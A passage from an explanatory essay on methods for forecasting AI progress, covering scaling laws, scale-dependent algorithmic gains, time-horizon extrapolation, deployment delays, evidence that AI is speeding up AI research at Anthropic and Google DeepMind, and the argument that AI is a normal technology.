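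Pre-training supports the second assumption best. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller runs, and researchers now have a usable scaling curve for reinforcement learning too. But before residual connections, deeper image classifiers weren't reliably more accurate, and BigGAN's larger runs collapsed. A scaling law describes a method that already trains reliably, so it can't predict a new fault that appears only at a larger size. It also usually predicts the loss, which is a poor measure of consistency.

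Growth in inputs may slow too. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### If better algorithms need more computation

A slowdown in computing would do more damage than it first appears if the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Forecasters commonly write

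C = A · T,

where C is a model's capability, T is the computation used to train it and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. They can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as C/T and project it separately. An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative, in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computation to make use of it:

C = min(A, T) · T.

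With some made-up numbers, the two formulas give:

| Situation | A | T | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Better algorithms, same computation | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Better algorithms, ten times the computation | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Now suppose researchers always have more good ideas than they can use, so that A stays above T. The second formula then gives C = T². If computation doubles every year, capability grows fourfold a year. A forecaster who divides by T concludes that algorithms are improving twofold a year. If growth in computation then slows to 1.4-fold a year, the forecaster expects capability to grow 2.8-fold (1.4 × 2), but it grows only about twofold (1.4²). Measured algorithmic progress falls from twofold to 1.4-fold a year, even though researchers are as productive as before.

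Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimates to illustrate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. Between 2017 and 2025, pre-training efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the amounts of computation developers actually used, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

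Forethought finds that the history has mixed implications for forecasts. If past progress at constant computation was slower than people thought, future progress at constant computation may be slow too. But each increase in computation may bring a new set of useful algorithms within reach, and past progress is a poor guide to how many there will be or how good. Forethought also finds no conclusive evidence on whether the gains from reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent improvement, depend on scale. They probably do, since a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, but nobody has measured them at different scales as Gundlach's team did for pre-training.

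Cunningham and colleagues offer another reason for caution. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If computation stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more from small runs, as university laboratories already do.

Josephson uses multi-query attention, which saves memory, to show how hard it can be to spot a scale-dependent method early. It looked unimpressive in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on models too small to run short of memory. Josephson also reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though developers worldwide now do fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more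 computation than most researchers had a few years ago.

### Extending test scores and time horizons

A forecaster can also extrapolate the trend in test results without modeling the inputs. This assumes that the pace of improvement stays the same or changes in a known way, and that the test measures something that matters outside the test.

New methods have already changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. A forecast that extended the 2023 trend would have missed the acceleration.

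The calculation also depends on guesses that no data can settle yet. Going from a time horizon of h to one of H takes log₂(H/h) doublings. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo revised two such guesses. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, from three years to one.

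Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026. Counting a year as 2,000 working hours, the old guesses require 12.5 doublings and give late 2031, while the new ones require 10.9 and give late 2029. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His dates are earlier than these partly because the group's model also lets AI speed up research. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would.

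Image classifiers lost accuracy on new pictures, which showed that a test may not represent ordinary use. Naam sees a larger gap for agents. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the tasks that agents complete with 80% success at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, the forecasts would be only 20 months early at four months per doubling. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because agents improved more slowly on OpenAI's real work between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That record covers only five months, and staff may have been giving agents harder tasks during that time.

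Models also do worse on other tests of real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the organization.

### Reasoning from past delays

The remaining method uses the time earlier demonstrations took to become services to forecast how long a new one will take. It assumes that failures in the new service would have similar consequences to failures in the earlier ones, and that the same kinds of people could catch them.

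About two years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Diffusion models took about as long to go from their first high-quality pictures, in 2020, to powering the best-known image generators. For self-driving cars, a forecaster can get very different delays by choosing which demonstration to count from. Waymo's first public service came about 6 years after Andrej Karpathy's ride, 13 years after DARPA's last race and 34 years after Carnegie Mellon's truck.

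The cases are more useful for predicting which services will become reliable first than for predicting when. An agent that edits a copy of a program is like a chat assistant, because a person or a test can reject its work. An agent that makes payments without approval is more like a self-driving car. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* similarly argues, about jobs, that automating 99.9% of a process can be worth far less than automating all of it if someone still has to be there for the rest.

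Self-driving cars also took a long time because human engineers spent years on rare situations. If AI could do most of that engineering, reaching the same level of reliability might take much less time.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All three methods extend trends from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI now does a growing share of it, future progress may be faster than past rates imply.

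The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on its combined index of tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

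METR cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a road map". Naam reports that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

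Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

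| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research of each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

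The five dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it. The group also admits that its model was wrong. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026, and the group couldn't establish why the model failed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

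A speed-up doesn't have to feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up progress without any growth in staff or computation. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. If r is the proportional rise in research effort that each extra point brings, their condition is

R · r · 6.5 > 1.

They estimate R, the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in research effort, at about 1. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. The condition therefore requires r to be more than about 0.15, or 15% more research effort per point.

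Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points. That is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), so the left side of the condition is only about 0.6. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each point is growing. Their result is compatible with METR's, because AI can make research 1.7 times as fast even if progress still needs more chips and people to keep accelerating.

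They also explain why a burst of progress might run out. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts total computation to 55% of the original, a 1.8-fold gain, and further improvements to that stage could not raise the gain above twofold. In METR's experiments on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run.

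Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. It also reports that an index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091, which is 30% faster but not a statistically significant difference. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

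In late November, however, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster development of recent models to advances in self-improvement in comments to the *Financial Times*, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, adds that Kavukcuoglu intends to keep people overseeing the process.

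The two statements could both be true. The 30% rise may be real or due to chance, and Google has released at least one newer model, Neon, since the report. But the report includes measurements and neither account of the interview does, so the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers.

OpenAI has published a survey asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that the agents do a lot of useful work, but don't show how much faster the resulting models improve.

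### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who documented data leakage in 17 scientific fields, make the best-known argument for slower change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines. Safety testing slows adoption further in work where errors are dangerous, and they give self-driving cars as an example.

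The economic record so far supports their view. Todd found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which has clearly come true, from the prediction that it would transform the world, which has not yet.

This argument is weakest for the AI companies. They use the tools they build, so they can change how they work without first persuading a hospital or a regulator, and they can check much of their code automatically. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow, easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broad abilities that most of the economy depends on. If so, AI research could speed up a lot while most services still arrived slowly.

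In later replies, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger general AI existed, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon that could happen.
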